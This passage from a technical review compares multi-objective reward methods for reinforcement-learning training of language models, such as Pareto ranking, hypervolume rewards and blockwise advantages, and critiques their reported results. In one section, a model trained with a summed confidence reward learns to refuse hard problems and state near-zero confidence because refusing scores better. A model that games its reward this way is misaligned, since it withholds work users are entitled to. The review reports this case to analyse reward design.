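| Qwen3-1.7B, three rewards | 59.8% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, three rewards | 64.2% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |

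GPDPO scored highest in all four rows. Its largest lead, 2.5 points over GD²PO, amounts to 15 of the benchmark's 597 questions, and its other leads over the next-best method are three to seven questions. Each figure comes from one selected training run. When the Alibaba team ran other models repeatedly on this benchmark, scores varied by more than most of these leads, so GPDPO's first place in every row is better evidence than the size of any single lead.

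Xu and colleagues also replaced dominance with the order of the summed rewards. With two rewards, the smaller model's accuracy then fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD²PO. They conclude that the benefit comes from pairs on which the rewards agree, not merely from having more pairs. But a sum with positive weights orders those pairs in the same way, so this version differs only by adding pairs on which the rewards disagree. If they summed the raw rewards, correctness, with its much wider range, would decide the order of most of the added pairs, favouring the more correct response. It is unclear why that would lower accuracy. Chance may explain part of the drop, since just raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

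Most of the recovered pairs also provide little information about correctness. In the GPDPO run with two rewards, 56% of them matched equally correct responses, and the better one had longer reasoning. The length score moves in steps of 0.01, so about five extra words can be enough to decide a pair. Only 12% of the pairs had one response that won on both rewards. Restricting the loss to these pairs gave an accuracy of 63.5%.

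### Every ranking that fits

Yamashita and colleagues train on dominance alone, without a conflict filter or a summed reward. Their method, POLPO (partial-order likelihood policy optimisation), gives each response a score $s_j=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y_j)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j))$. Plackett–Luce, a standard ranking model, converts these scores into a probability for each ranking. The ranking is filled from the top, and each remaining response comes next with probability proportional to $e^{s_j}$. POLPO maximises the total probability of all rankings that respect the dominance relations.

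For programs A, B and C, the only requirement is that A comes before C. Three of the six possible rankings meet it, and their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_C}}$$

B's score no longer appears, so the loss favours no particular position for B. Yamashita and colleagues calculate such totals exactly with a dynamic program that works through subsets of the group. In the coding experiments, this added less than 0.1% to training time with groups of eight, which have at most 256 subsets. A group of 16 has 65,536 subsets, and each further response doubles the number.

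The team first tested POLPO on a small program-writing task. The program had to return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO with a reward for the share of tests passed reached that level in seven of 15 runs within 512,000 programs, and GRPO with a reward for passing every test never did.

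With the numbers 3 and 11, GRPO on the pass rate averaged 98% partway through training but had almost no chance of handling 33 correctly. Because 33 is the only input divisible by both numbers, a program that fails only there still earns 59 of the 60 points. POLPO's different loss does not fully explain its advantage. When Yamashita and colleagues kept that loss but ranked programs by pass rate, learning was slower for two of the three number pairs and failed in two of five runs for the third. For language models, they report improvements over scalar rewards on the coding benchmarks MBPP and APPS, though the APPS results come from one training seed.

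### Turning ranks into advantages

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, sort the whole group instead of training on pairs. Their method, ParetoPO, trains agents to answer correctly with few tool calls. Rank 1 contains every rollout that no other rollout dominates. After setting those aside, the program gives rank 2 to the rollouts that nothing left dominates, and so on. If there are N ranks, a rollout in rank ρ gets the score

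$$A=N-\rho+1+\beta\,(\hat r_w-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ is the rollout's weighted total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. With β at most 1, the weights cannot place a rollout above another in a better rank, but they still determine the order within each rank. The experiments use β = 0.5 and start with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for efficiency.

The efficiency reward is $e^{-0.7k}$, where k is the absolute difference between a rollout's number of calls and the fewest calls in any successful rollout so far. A rollout with one extra call earns about 0.50, and one with two extra calls earns about 0.25. The table shows an example group of five rollouts. Its last two columns give the score and the weighted total after the usual GRPO normalisation.

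| Rollout | Rewards | Rank | Score | Pareto ranking | Plain-sum GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no extra calls | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Correct, one extra call | 1, 0.50 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, no extra calls | 0, 1 | 2 | 1.75 | −0.06 | −0.69 |
| Correct, two extra calls | 1, 0.25 | 3 | 1.25 | −0.63 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, one extra call | 0, 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.20 | −1.32 |

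Pareto ranking puts an efficient wrong answer above a correct answer that used two extra calls. The correct answer drops to rank 3 because a slightly more efficient correct answer dominates it, while only the best rollout dominates the wrong answer. Each rank counts for one full point, however small the differences between the answers, so few developers would choose this order deliberately.

The scores are also all positive. Using them as advantages without subtracting a baseline would raise the probability of every sampled rollout, including the worst. The paper says only that it uses these scores to update the policy with GRPO, without specifying whether it subtracts a baseline.

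The next table lists accuracy, then the average number of tool calls. The agent can use a Python interpreter for the competition problems in MATH500 and search Wikipedia for the factual questions in Natural Questions. OTC-GRPO is an earlier method that also discourages tool calls.

| Training | MATH500, 1.5B | MATH500, 7B | Natural Questions, 3B | Natural Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 77.8%, 2.1 | 82.2%, 2.2 | 40.4%, 1.4 | 39.9%, 1.7 |
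| OTC-GRPO | 74.0%, 1.3 | 81.0%, 1.5 | 44.4%, 1.0 | 44.4%, 1.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 71.2%, 2.0 | 80.8%, 1.9 | 41.2%, 1.8 | 41.5%, 1.4 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0%, 0.9 | 84.6%, 1.2 | 48.0%, 0.9 | 50.1%, 0.9 |

ParetoPO was more accurate and used tools more efficiently in every column. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary tool calls add noise and lengthen the run, so removing them can also improve accuracy. If so, the two rewards did not really conflict at the start of training.

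The ranking itself explains only part of the lead. Replacing it with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH500 with the 1.5B model and by 1.1 points on Natural Questions with the 3B model. Even without the ranking, the method beat the best alternative on Natural Questions by 2.5 points. MO-GRPO should give tool calls as much influence as accuracy, yet it barely reduced the number of calls on MATH500, so it may not have been configured well for that comparison.

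The weights still mattered a great deal. With a weight of 0.2 on accuracy instead of 0.6, the smaller mathematics model's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.5% and its calls from 0.9 to 0.6. (The same weights also apply in a first stage of training, before the ranking starts.)

Li and colleagues also give a convergence proof, but the condition it establishes holds whenever the expected update is zero. That condition does not rule out a small step that would improve every reward.

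### Rewarding what a response adds to the set

A set of responses can also be measured by its hypervolume, the size of the region it dominates above a reference point. This is an area for two rewards and a volume for three. With two rewards and a reference point at (0, 0), a response scoring (3, 1) covers a rectangle with an area of 3, and so does one scoring (1, 3). The rectangles overlap in a square with an area of 1, so the set's hypervolume is 5. Adding a response that scores (2, 2) raises it to 6, so that response contributes 1. Adding one that scores (1, 1) instead contributes nothing, because the set already dominates it.

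The simplest way to use hypervolume in GRPO is to score each response by its own hypervolume, which is the product of its distances from the reference point. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) does this for the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of summaries. With two rewards and a reference point of (0, 0), a response at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.25 and one at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.09, although both have a sum of 1. But this method still combines the rewards into one number per response, with a built-in preference for balance.

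ParetoPO's first stage uses hypervolume differently, in a method adapted from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025). It keeps an archive of the best combinations of average rewards so far and multiplies the weighted total by a factor that grows when a new model increases the archive's hypervolume. In the published algorithm, this factor is the same for every rollout in a training step. Plain-sum GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Even without that division, a common factor could not change the balance between two rewards. Yet replacing this stage's changing weights with fixed ones lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on MATH500 and 0.7 on Natural Questions. If the code follows the published algorithm, differences of this size can arise by chance.

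Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) directly reward contributions to a set in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their models write code that describes digital circuits, and the team wants circuits with different trade-offs between power, delay and area so that a designer can choose among them. The prompt contains the specification and the circuits written so far, with their measurements, and the model writes the next one. A circuit that fails its functional test gets a reward of 0. One that passes gets 1 plus its hypervolume contribution, which the team caps at 3 to keep training stable.

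Each objective is the ratio of a known correct circuit's power, delay or area to the new circuit's, so higher is better. Suppose the history contains only a circuit at (1, 1, 1), and the model writes one with half the power, twice the delay and the same area, at (2, 0.5, 1). The box from the origin to the new point has a volume of 1, and half of it overlaps the earlier circuit's box, so the new circuit adds 0.5 to the total volume covered. An exact copy of the earlier circuit adds nothing. A reward equal to the product of the three ratios would be 1 for both the new circuit and the copy.

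After each round of training, the best new circuit joins the history for the next round, up to a limit of five. In the evaluation, models wrote ten circuits in sequence for each of 45 problems. The table shows how much of a reference hypervolume these circuits covered. The reference hypervolume is that of the best set found by all methods together.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
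| No further training | 19.1% | 38.4% |
| Product reward, one circuit at a time | 18.0% | 37.8% |
| Product reward, with circuit history | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| Hypervolume contribution, with circuit history | 32.4% | 43.2% |

The hypervolume reward's headline gain over the usual product reward is 14.4 points for the 3B model (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 27.0) and 5.4 points for the 7B model. But this comparison also changes the prompts and the training data. The product reward used 889 problems, while the hypervolume reward used 78 that the team selected because area and delay conflicted. The last two rows isolate the reward better, since both used the same training procedure and the same 78 problems, and they show a gain of about 11 points for each model. Takeshita and colleagues found that the product reward led models to repeat earlier circuits, and that penalising repetition recovered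 only part of the difference.

When the team pooled the circuits from 30 attempts per problem, the untrained 7B model covered about as much as the trained one. Training therefore seems to help the larger model find a varied set of circuits in fewer attempts, but it doesn't clearly extend what the model can eventually find.

The method needs a hypervolume calculation for every rollout, and Takeshita and colleagues warn that this calculation becomes harder as objectives are added. With three objectives and a handful of circuits, it probably takes little compute compared with running the design software, which has to lay out and measure every circuit that passes. Using the model also takes more compute, since it has to write and measure several circuits instead of one.

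### How often one response dominates another

Two responses are comparable only if no two rewards rank them in opposite orders. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the probability of this as $2^{1-M}$ for M independent rewards that almost never tie, because each of the two responses has probability $2^{-M}$ of winning on every reward.

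| Rewards | Chance that one response dominates | Expected pairs in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 of 28 |
| 3 | 25% | 7 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.05 |

Positive correlations between rewards raise these chances, and negative ones lower them. Ties also help, which is how POLPO could learn from 60 tests. Many of the tests pass or fail together, so one program can match another on most tests and beat it on the rest. Ten learned scores for tone, helpfulness and similar qualities would help less because they rarely tie. In Allmendinger and colleagues' experiments on artificial problems, fewer than 5% of candidates were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

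If no response in a group dominates another, POLPO's loss is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. GPDPO has no pairs to add, and GD²PO's sign filter discards more rollouts as the number of rewards grows, so little signal may remain from either source. ParetoPO puts every rollout in rank 1, where the score depends only on the weighted total, so after normalisation its advantages equal those of plain-sum GRPO.

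Researchers met this problem earlier in evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, ranks candidates the same way ParetoPO does. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) shows that, on a test problem with many objectives where every candidate is Pareto optimal, the algorithm removes an essentially random set at each selection and so probably loses useful candidates. Xu and colleagues tested GPDPO with only two and three rewards, citing a lack of suitable benchmarks with more rewards.

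### Small differences and missing preferences

Dominance depends on which score is higher, not on how much higher it is. Responses scoring (0.90, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.51) are incomparable because the first is 0.80 higher on one reward but 0.01 lower on the other. This makes unreliable rewards a particular problem. If a developer pairs a 0-or-1 correctness reward with a style score that is pure noise, a correct answer will fail to dominate a wrong one half the time, and which of two correct answers dominates will be random. Rounding scores to a coarser scale would prevent many of these problems, but the developer would then have to decide which differences are too small to matter.

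Every reward can prevent one answer from dominating another, however unimportant that reward is. Dominance alone will therefore never train the model to prefer a correct answer without tags to a wrong answer with them, even if the developer is certain that the correct one is better. Nor will it train the model to prefer a harmless refusal to a dangerous answer that is slightly more helpful.

Dominance also does not choose between trade-offs. None of the three translations from the previous section dominates another, so using dominance removes the weighted sum's pressure against the compromise but does not favour it. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) notes that favouring some objectives can separate such cases if the order of priority is valid, but may lead the search to miss solutions people would have preferred.

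The methods in this section introduce preferences at different points. ParetoPO uses weights within each rank, and GPDPO keeps the weighted advantages in its main loss. With hypervolume, the choice of reference point introduces a preference. Suppose the set already contains (3, 1) and (1, 3). With a reference point at (0, 0), a response at (2, 2) contributes 1 and one at (4, 0.2) contributes only 0.2. Moving the reference point to (0, −2) raises the second contribution to 2.2 and leaves the first at 1, so the extreme response now contributes more than the balanced one. POLPO needs no explicit preference in its coding tasks because a program that passes every test dominates all programs that don't, so the best outcome involves no trade-off.

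## Can each reward be applied only to the part of the response it judges?

The Pareto methods above still give every token in a response the same credit. If a response has a sound derivation but is missing a tag, the format penalty makes the derivation less likely too. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this happens whenever the only reward is for the finished response.

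Most of these misplaced updates cancel over many rollouts. The same kind of derivation appears in some responses with the tag and in others without it, so the format reward sometimes raises the derivation's probability and sometimes lowers it. The updates that don't cancel add noise, which slows learning. Applying each reward only to the tokens it judges would reduce this noise, but it can also change what the model learns to do, because one part of a response often affects the reward for another.

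### A solution and a stated confidence

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem and then states its confidence q, between 0 and 1. The solution reward c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence reward is $-(q-c)^2$, the negative of the Brier score, and its average is highest when q equals the true chance that the answer is right. Each advantage below is a reward minus a mean, without division by a standard deviation.

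| Rollout | Solution reward | Confidence reward | Whole response | Solution block | Confidence block, group mean | Confidence block, same-outcome mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right, q = 0.9 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2: right, q = 0.6 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| 3: wrong, q = 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | −1.03 | −0.5 | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| 4: wrong, q = 0.4 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

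If the developer adds the two rewards, every token in rollout 4 gets an advantage of −0.38. The update then makes both the wrong answer and the sensible doubt about it less likely. If the solution and the doubt get separate advantages, the update makes the solution less likely and the doubt more likely.

### One advantage per block

Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this idea into a version of GRPO. A program splits each response at its tags into K blocks, here the solution and the confidence report. Each block k has its own reward, and subtracting a baseline from that reward gives the block's advantage $A_{k,j}$. The objective applies this advantage only to the block's own tokens, $T_{k,j}$:

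$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|T_{k,j}|}\sum_{t\in T_{k,j}}\min\big[\rho_{j,t}A_{k,j},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_{k,j}\big]$$

The objective averages over the tokens in each block, then adds the averages. A confidence report of 20 tokens therefore counts as much as a solution of 980 tokens, and each token in the report has 49 times the weight of a token in the solution. A developer can change this balance with block weights, which Pavlenko and colleagues leave at 1.

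The group mean is a fair baseline for the solutions, which all follow the same prompt, but not for the confidence reports, which follow different solutions. In the table, rollouts 2 and 4 have the same confidence reward, so subtracting the group mean gives both an advantage of 0.13. But rollout 2's confidence of 0.6 is poor for a right answer, for which rollout 1 reported 0.9, while rollout 4's 0.4 is good for a wrong answer. The advantages are the same because part of the confidence reward depends on the solution, which the confidence tokens can no longer change.

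The ideal baseline is the average reward of many confidence reports written after the same solution. Sampling these for every rollout would take a lot of compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits similar sampling when training agents by generating continuations only around segments that a judge model has picked as potentially decisive.

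Pavlenko and colleagues avoid extra sampling with an outcome-conditioned baseline. It compares a confidence report only with reports in the same group that followed the same outcome, right or wrong. The last column of the table shows the result, with −0.08 for rollout 2 and 0.33 for rollout 4. The baseline matches the ideal one if the outcome o captures everything in the earlier text that affects the expected reward:

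$$\mathbb E[r_k \mid x, X_{<k}] = \mathbb E[r_k \mid x, o]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $X_{<k}$ is the text of the earlier blocks. The condition fails, for example, if a lucky guess and a careful proof both reach the right answer but lead to different confidence reports. That failure mostly adds noise, because subtracting an amount that does not depend on the confidence tokens does not change the average direction of the update.

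Rare outcomes cause a bias, though. The mean for each outcome includes the rollout's own reward, which multiplies the advantages by (n−1)/n when n rollouts share that outcome. Suppose two of 32 answers are right, and the model cannot tell which. This halves the advantages for the right answers but shrinks those for the wrong ones by only a thirtieth. The updates that raise and lower confidence then balance at 1/30, or about 3%, although 6% of the answers are right. Averaging only the other rollouts with the same outcome would fix this, except when there are no others. Pavlenko and colleagues warn that small subgroups make the baseline noisy and suggest blending it with the group mean.

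### A close match with a well-designed sum

To check the baselines, the team used fixed solutions to 100 problems and sampled 32 confidence reports after each solution from a well-calibrated 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The outcome-conditioned baseline produced advantages closest to the ideal ones, for both right and wrong solutions.

The team then trained three Qwen2.5 models with groups of 32. They mainly compared their method with RLCR, an earlier method by Damani and colleagues that adds the two rewards into $c-(q-c)^2$. The table shows accuracy, then expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ranges of confidence.

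| Model and test | RLCR (summed) | Blockwise, group mean | Blockwise, same-outcome mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct, MATH500 | 68.7%, 0.059 | 66.4%, 0.069 | 67.9%, 0.030 |
| 7B Base, MATH500 | 75.0%, 0.043 | 72.7%, 0.020 | 75.1%, 0.032 |
| 7B Base, AIME | 9.4%, 0.092 | 8.2%, 0.094 | 9.5%, 0.126 |
| 7B Instruct, MATH500 | 78.6%, 0.031 | 76.6%, 0.032 | 77.3%, 0.040 |
| 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 89.8%, 0.032 | 82.4%, 0.125 | 89.1%, 0.032 |

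The better baseline matters because the group mean usually lowered accuracy and did badly on GSM8K. But even with the better baseline, blockwise training performed only about as well as RLCR's summed reward. It halved the smallest model's calibration error but raised the 7B base model's on AIME. The published standard errors cover variation in the test samples, not between training runs, so small differences are weak evidence. If misplaced credit did serious harm in this task, RLCR should have done clearly worse than blockwise training, though large groups may have averaged out much of the noise.

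### When the sum favours refusing

RLCR also benefits from its choice of confidence reward. If a model has probability p of being right and states a confidence of q = p, its expected total reward is p − p(1−p) = p², which always increases with the chance of being right.

Pavlenko and colleagues also tried the log-likelihood reward, $c\ln q+(1-c)\ln(1-q)$, which likewise has its best average when the stated confidence is accurate. The expected total is now

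$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. When the model has an even chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.19. If it declines to answer and states a confidence near zero, its reward is almost exactly 0. In training with the summed reward, the model often learned to do this. In one example, it wrote that it did not understand an equation, answered "Unable to determine" and gave a confidence of 0.001.

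Refusing hard problems raised the expected total reward, so the confidence reward pushed the model towards refusal. Blockwise training avoided this because the confidence reward never reached the solution tokens. The separation helped here by changing a badly chosen goal, not by reducing noise. With blockwise training, the 7B base model scored 76.7% on MATH500 after 1,024 steps, although it learned more slowly than with the Brier reward (69.7% against 75.1% after 512 steps).

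Applying each reward only to the part it judges can also remove credit for helping a later part succeed. Pavlenko and colleagues also trained a model to attempt each problem twice in one response, with a reward for each attempt. The first attempt gets no credit for a wrong start that makes the second one succeed. Similarly, a plan that is useful only because it improves the code that follows would get no credit for that improvement. In the experiment, the second attempt was consistently better than the first, but there was no summed-reward run for comparison.

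A developer could instead give each block its own reward plus the rewards of all later blocks. This keeps the effects of earlier text on later rewards and removes only the noise from rewards that earlier text has already determined. With the log-likelihood reward, however, this approach would bring back the incentive to refuse.

### Separate rewards and data types, shared tokens

Parallel Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO) is also meant to keep rewards from interfering with each other, but it applies every reward's advantage to every token in the response. Tang, Gaoyang and colleagues developed it in *Chart Deep Research in LVLMs via Parallel Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) to train models that analyse charts. PRPO normalises each reward separately, computes a clipped objective for each, and adds the weighted objectives.

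Before clipping takes effect, PRPO is equivalent to separate normalisation, because adding the objectives is the same as adding the advantages. The two differ only for tokens whose probability has moved past a clipping limit. Suppose a rollout has advantages of 1.5 and −1, each with weight 0.5, and a token's probability has risen above the upper limit. Under separate normalisation, the combined advantage of 0.25 is clipped and has no further effect on that token. PRPO clips only the term with the positive advantage, so the negative advantage still pushes the token's probability down.

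PRPO also separates data by the skill it requires, such as extracting facts or forecasting. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o label about 10,000 training examples by skill. PRPO compares each rollout with all rollouts for the same skill, not just those for the same prompt. If a rollout's advantage is too extreme, PRPO returns the rollout to its own prompt's group and recalculates the advantage.

This pooling makes a question's difficulty part of the advantage. Suppose three of four answers to an easy question are right, and one of four to a hard question. GRPO gives a right answer an advantage of 0.5 on the easy question and 1.5 on the hard one. Pooling the eight answers gives both 0.94. When all the answers to one question are right, pooling can still provide a signal, but it pushes all of them up without comparing them with each other.

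The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model and tested it on its own benchmark, where a model has to find an error inserted into a report on a chart.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0% |
| GRPO | 61.7% |
| Separate rewards only | 64.3% |
| Separate data types only | 63.6% |
| PRPO (both) | 69.6% |

Together, the two changes gain 7.9 points over GRPO, well above the 4.4-point sum of their separate gains. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear whether the two changes reinforce each other. On ChartQAPro, an external benchmark, PRPO raised the overall score from 36.3% to 43.0%, while another team's GRPO-trained model scored 40.0%.

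A geometry experiment shows reward interference more clearly. Training on the accuracy reward alone reached 44.5%, and adding a format reward under GRPO lowered this to 42.0%. PRPO reached 48.8% with both rewards, without restricting either one to the tokens it judges.

### Finding the relevant tokens without fixed blocks

Blockwise training needs boundaries that a program can find, and Pavlenko and colleagues warn that wrong boundaries would bring the interference back. *Know When to Stop* (2026) divides untagged reasoning wherever the model's intermediate answer changes. This works only if there is an intermediate answer to track.

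Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use the information behind each reward instead. For a failed database query, this might be the error message or a reference query. Their method, MRTPO, runs the model over its finished response with all this information in the prompt, then again with one reward's information removed. At each token t, it measures the distance $d_{k,t}$ between the two sets of next-token probabilities. A large distance means that the information for reward k matters there. The reward's advantage at that token is then multiplied by

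$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{d_{k,t}}{\bar d_k}$$

where $\bar d_k$ is the average distance over the response and β, which is 0.5 in the experiments, sets how much of the advantage follows relevance. A token with four times the average distance gets a weight of 2.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. A missing tag therefore still lowers the probability of a sound derivation, but less strongly.

The method only roughly locates the part of a response that a constraint's checker reads. When a response met the constraint, that part made up about a tenth of the response and accounted for about 30% of the distance.

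Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, which uses the same reward-wise advantages but spreads them evenly across tokens. A 7B model trained with three rewards to write database queries averaged 73.2% accuracy with MRTPO and 71.6% with GDPO. Shuffling MRTPO's weights among the tokens lowered accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens received the credit. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, which suggests that most of the gain came from finding important tokens and a smaller part from treating the rewards separately.

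With 5 to 13 constraints per prompt, two models gained 2.4 and 3.2 points with MRTPO on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions, but the larger model lost 1.8 points on another benchmark.

On tool calling, with two rewards, MRTPO ended with results close to GDPO's but learned faster. After ten steps it produced the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. This fits the view that spreading credit evenly mainly adds noise. Each MRTPO training step took 10% to 20% longer.

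Some rewards cannot be tied to a particular part of the response. Zhai and colleagues note that their method cannot localise response length, so a length reward still has to apply evenly to every token. The same is true of rewards for overall tone or for consistency between the beginning and the end. If two rewards judge the same sentences, the developer still has to decide how to combine them.

### Does the conflict move into the shared parameters?

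Even when each reward is applied only to its own tokens, the rewards can produce conflicting gradients because they update the same model parameters. For example, a parameter might make the model more assertive, which helps it commit to an answer but also raises its stated confidence. If the model is overconfident, the reward on the solution block pushes this parameter up, while the reward on the confidence block pushes it down.

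Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Their proof assumes that confidence and correctness are positively correlated, so raising accuracy also raises confidence, which is already too high. But they hold the model's accuracy fixed when they differentiate the calibration error. Higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof suggests.

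Their method, DCPO, also gives the solution and the confidence report separate advantages. It handles the baseline problem differently, comparing each stated confidence with a blend of whether that answer is correct and the share of the group's answers that are correct. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, trained with groups of eight.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
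|---|---|---|
| GRPO on correctness, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The separation clearly helped here, and accuracy was no lower than with a correctness reward alone, so any conflict left in the shared parameters did little harm in this task. RLCR did worse than in the experiments by Pavlenko and colleagues, perhaps because smaller groups leave more noise, but the models and training data also differed.

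Ma and colleagues also tested separate parameters by training a small classifier to predict confidence after GRPO had finished. This cannot affect the solutions, so accuracy stayed at 60.4%, but the calibration error was 0.271, about twice DCPO's. The classifier received only statistics about the generated tokens, so this limited input may explain its poor result better than the lack of shared parameters does.

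## When is a plain weighted sum good enough?

Rewards for length or overall tone cannot be tied to particular tokens, so a developer who uses them still has to combine them. Adding them is the simplest way to do so, and in some conditions normalising each reward separately would hardly change the update.

### When the two methods nearly agree

Within one group, plain-sum GRPO and separate normalisation differ only in how much each reward counts and in the overall size of the advantages. If two equally weighted rewards have the same standard deviation in the group, both methods rank the rollouts identically. If one standard deviation is k times the other and the rewards have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two sets of advantages is

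$$\frac{(1+k)\sqrt{1+\rho}}{\sqrt{2\,(1+k^2+2\rho k)}}$$

| Correlation between the rewards | Equal spread | Twice the spread | Five times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The methods therefore differ greatly only when the rewards have unequal spreads, and the difference is larger when the rewards conflict. Two 0-or-1 rewards that both vary in a group of eight have standard deviations within a factor of about 1.5 of each other. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the advantages from the two methods have a correlation of about 0.98 or more.

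Unequal difficulty between rewards is a weaker reason to switch from a plain weighted sum. In NVIDIA's experiments with a length limit, the model raised the easier reward first under both methods, and gating protected accuracy more than the choice of normalisation did.

The plain sum also has a clear advantage when the weights are real prices. Suppose a company earns ten cents for each query its model resolves and pays one cent for each tool call. The weighted sum is then the company's profit, which is what it wants to raise. Separate normalisation would count a cent of cost more heavily than a cent of revenue whenever costs varied less than revenue within the group.

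### Tool calling, tested again

Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, who developed GD²PO, and the team that developed GPDPO both compared their own methods with plain-sum GRPO and GDPO, so neither team had a stake in which of those two baselines did better. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on API-Bank in Liu and colleagues' tests, with standard deviations over five runs. The last column gives GDPO's lead and its standard error, calculated from the published figures.

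| Model and rewards | Plain-sum GRPO | GDPO | GDPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | −0.6 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, two | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 0.3 (1.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | −1.6 (1.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three | 47.8 ± 8.0 | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 7.6 (3.7) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, three | 60.4 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 3.1 | 0.1 (2.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 56.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 2.0 | 3.8 (1.3) |

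With correctness and length as the only rewards, GDPO scored lower on two of the three models, but no difference was larger than its standard error. When format was added as a third reward, GDPO scored higher on all three. The only clear result of the six is the lead on the 8B model, which was three times its standard error.

The paper does not specify whether the five runs were separate training runs or repeated tests of one trained model. But repeated tests of one model on the same 597 questions would give a standard deviation of at most about two points, so standard deviations such as 6.4 and 8.0 almost certainly include differences between training runs.

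The plain sum may have done well with two rewards because correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and length only from 0 to 1. If four responses score −3, −3, 3 and 3 for correctness, the standard deviation is 3.46. If the length reward is unrelated to correctness and has a standard deviation of 0.1, its correlation with the advantage is only 0.03 under the plain sum, compared with 0.71 under GDPO. The plain sum therefore gave nearly all the influence to correctness, which is also what the benchmark measures. The length reward still reached at least 99% of its maximum, probably because it determined the advantages whenever all four responses were equally correct.

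The format reward changes this balance. A malformed call also gets the lowest correctness score, so format and correctness tend to rise together. Under separate normalisation, rewards that rise together reinforce each other, which gives length less relative influence. That would explain why GDPO did better with three rewards, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Xu and colleagues compared the two baselines in four settings, using one selected run of each. GDPO led in three of the settings, by 3, 4 and 8 questions out of 597. On Qwen3-4B with three rewards, it trailed by 11 questions, which breaks the pattern of GDPO doing better with more rewards. These differences, like GPDPO's own leads, are too small to confirm with single runs.

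The Alibaba team's other task was training for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose scores have similar ranges. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were practically the same, at 5.756 for plain-sum GRPO and 5.760 for GDPO. GDPO made the model slightly more helpful and slightly less harmless on all three test sets, so the methods differed mainly in how they balanced the two goals. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised both scores on all three sets, and the average rose from 5.43 to 5.60. The team did not report standard deviations for these results.

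### Molecules and captions

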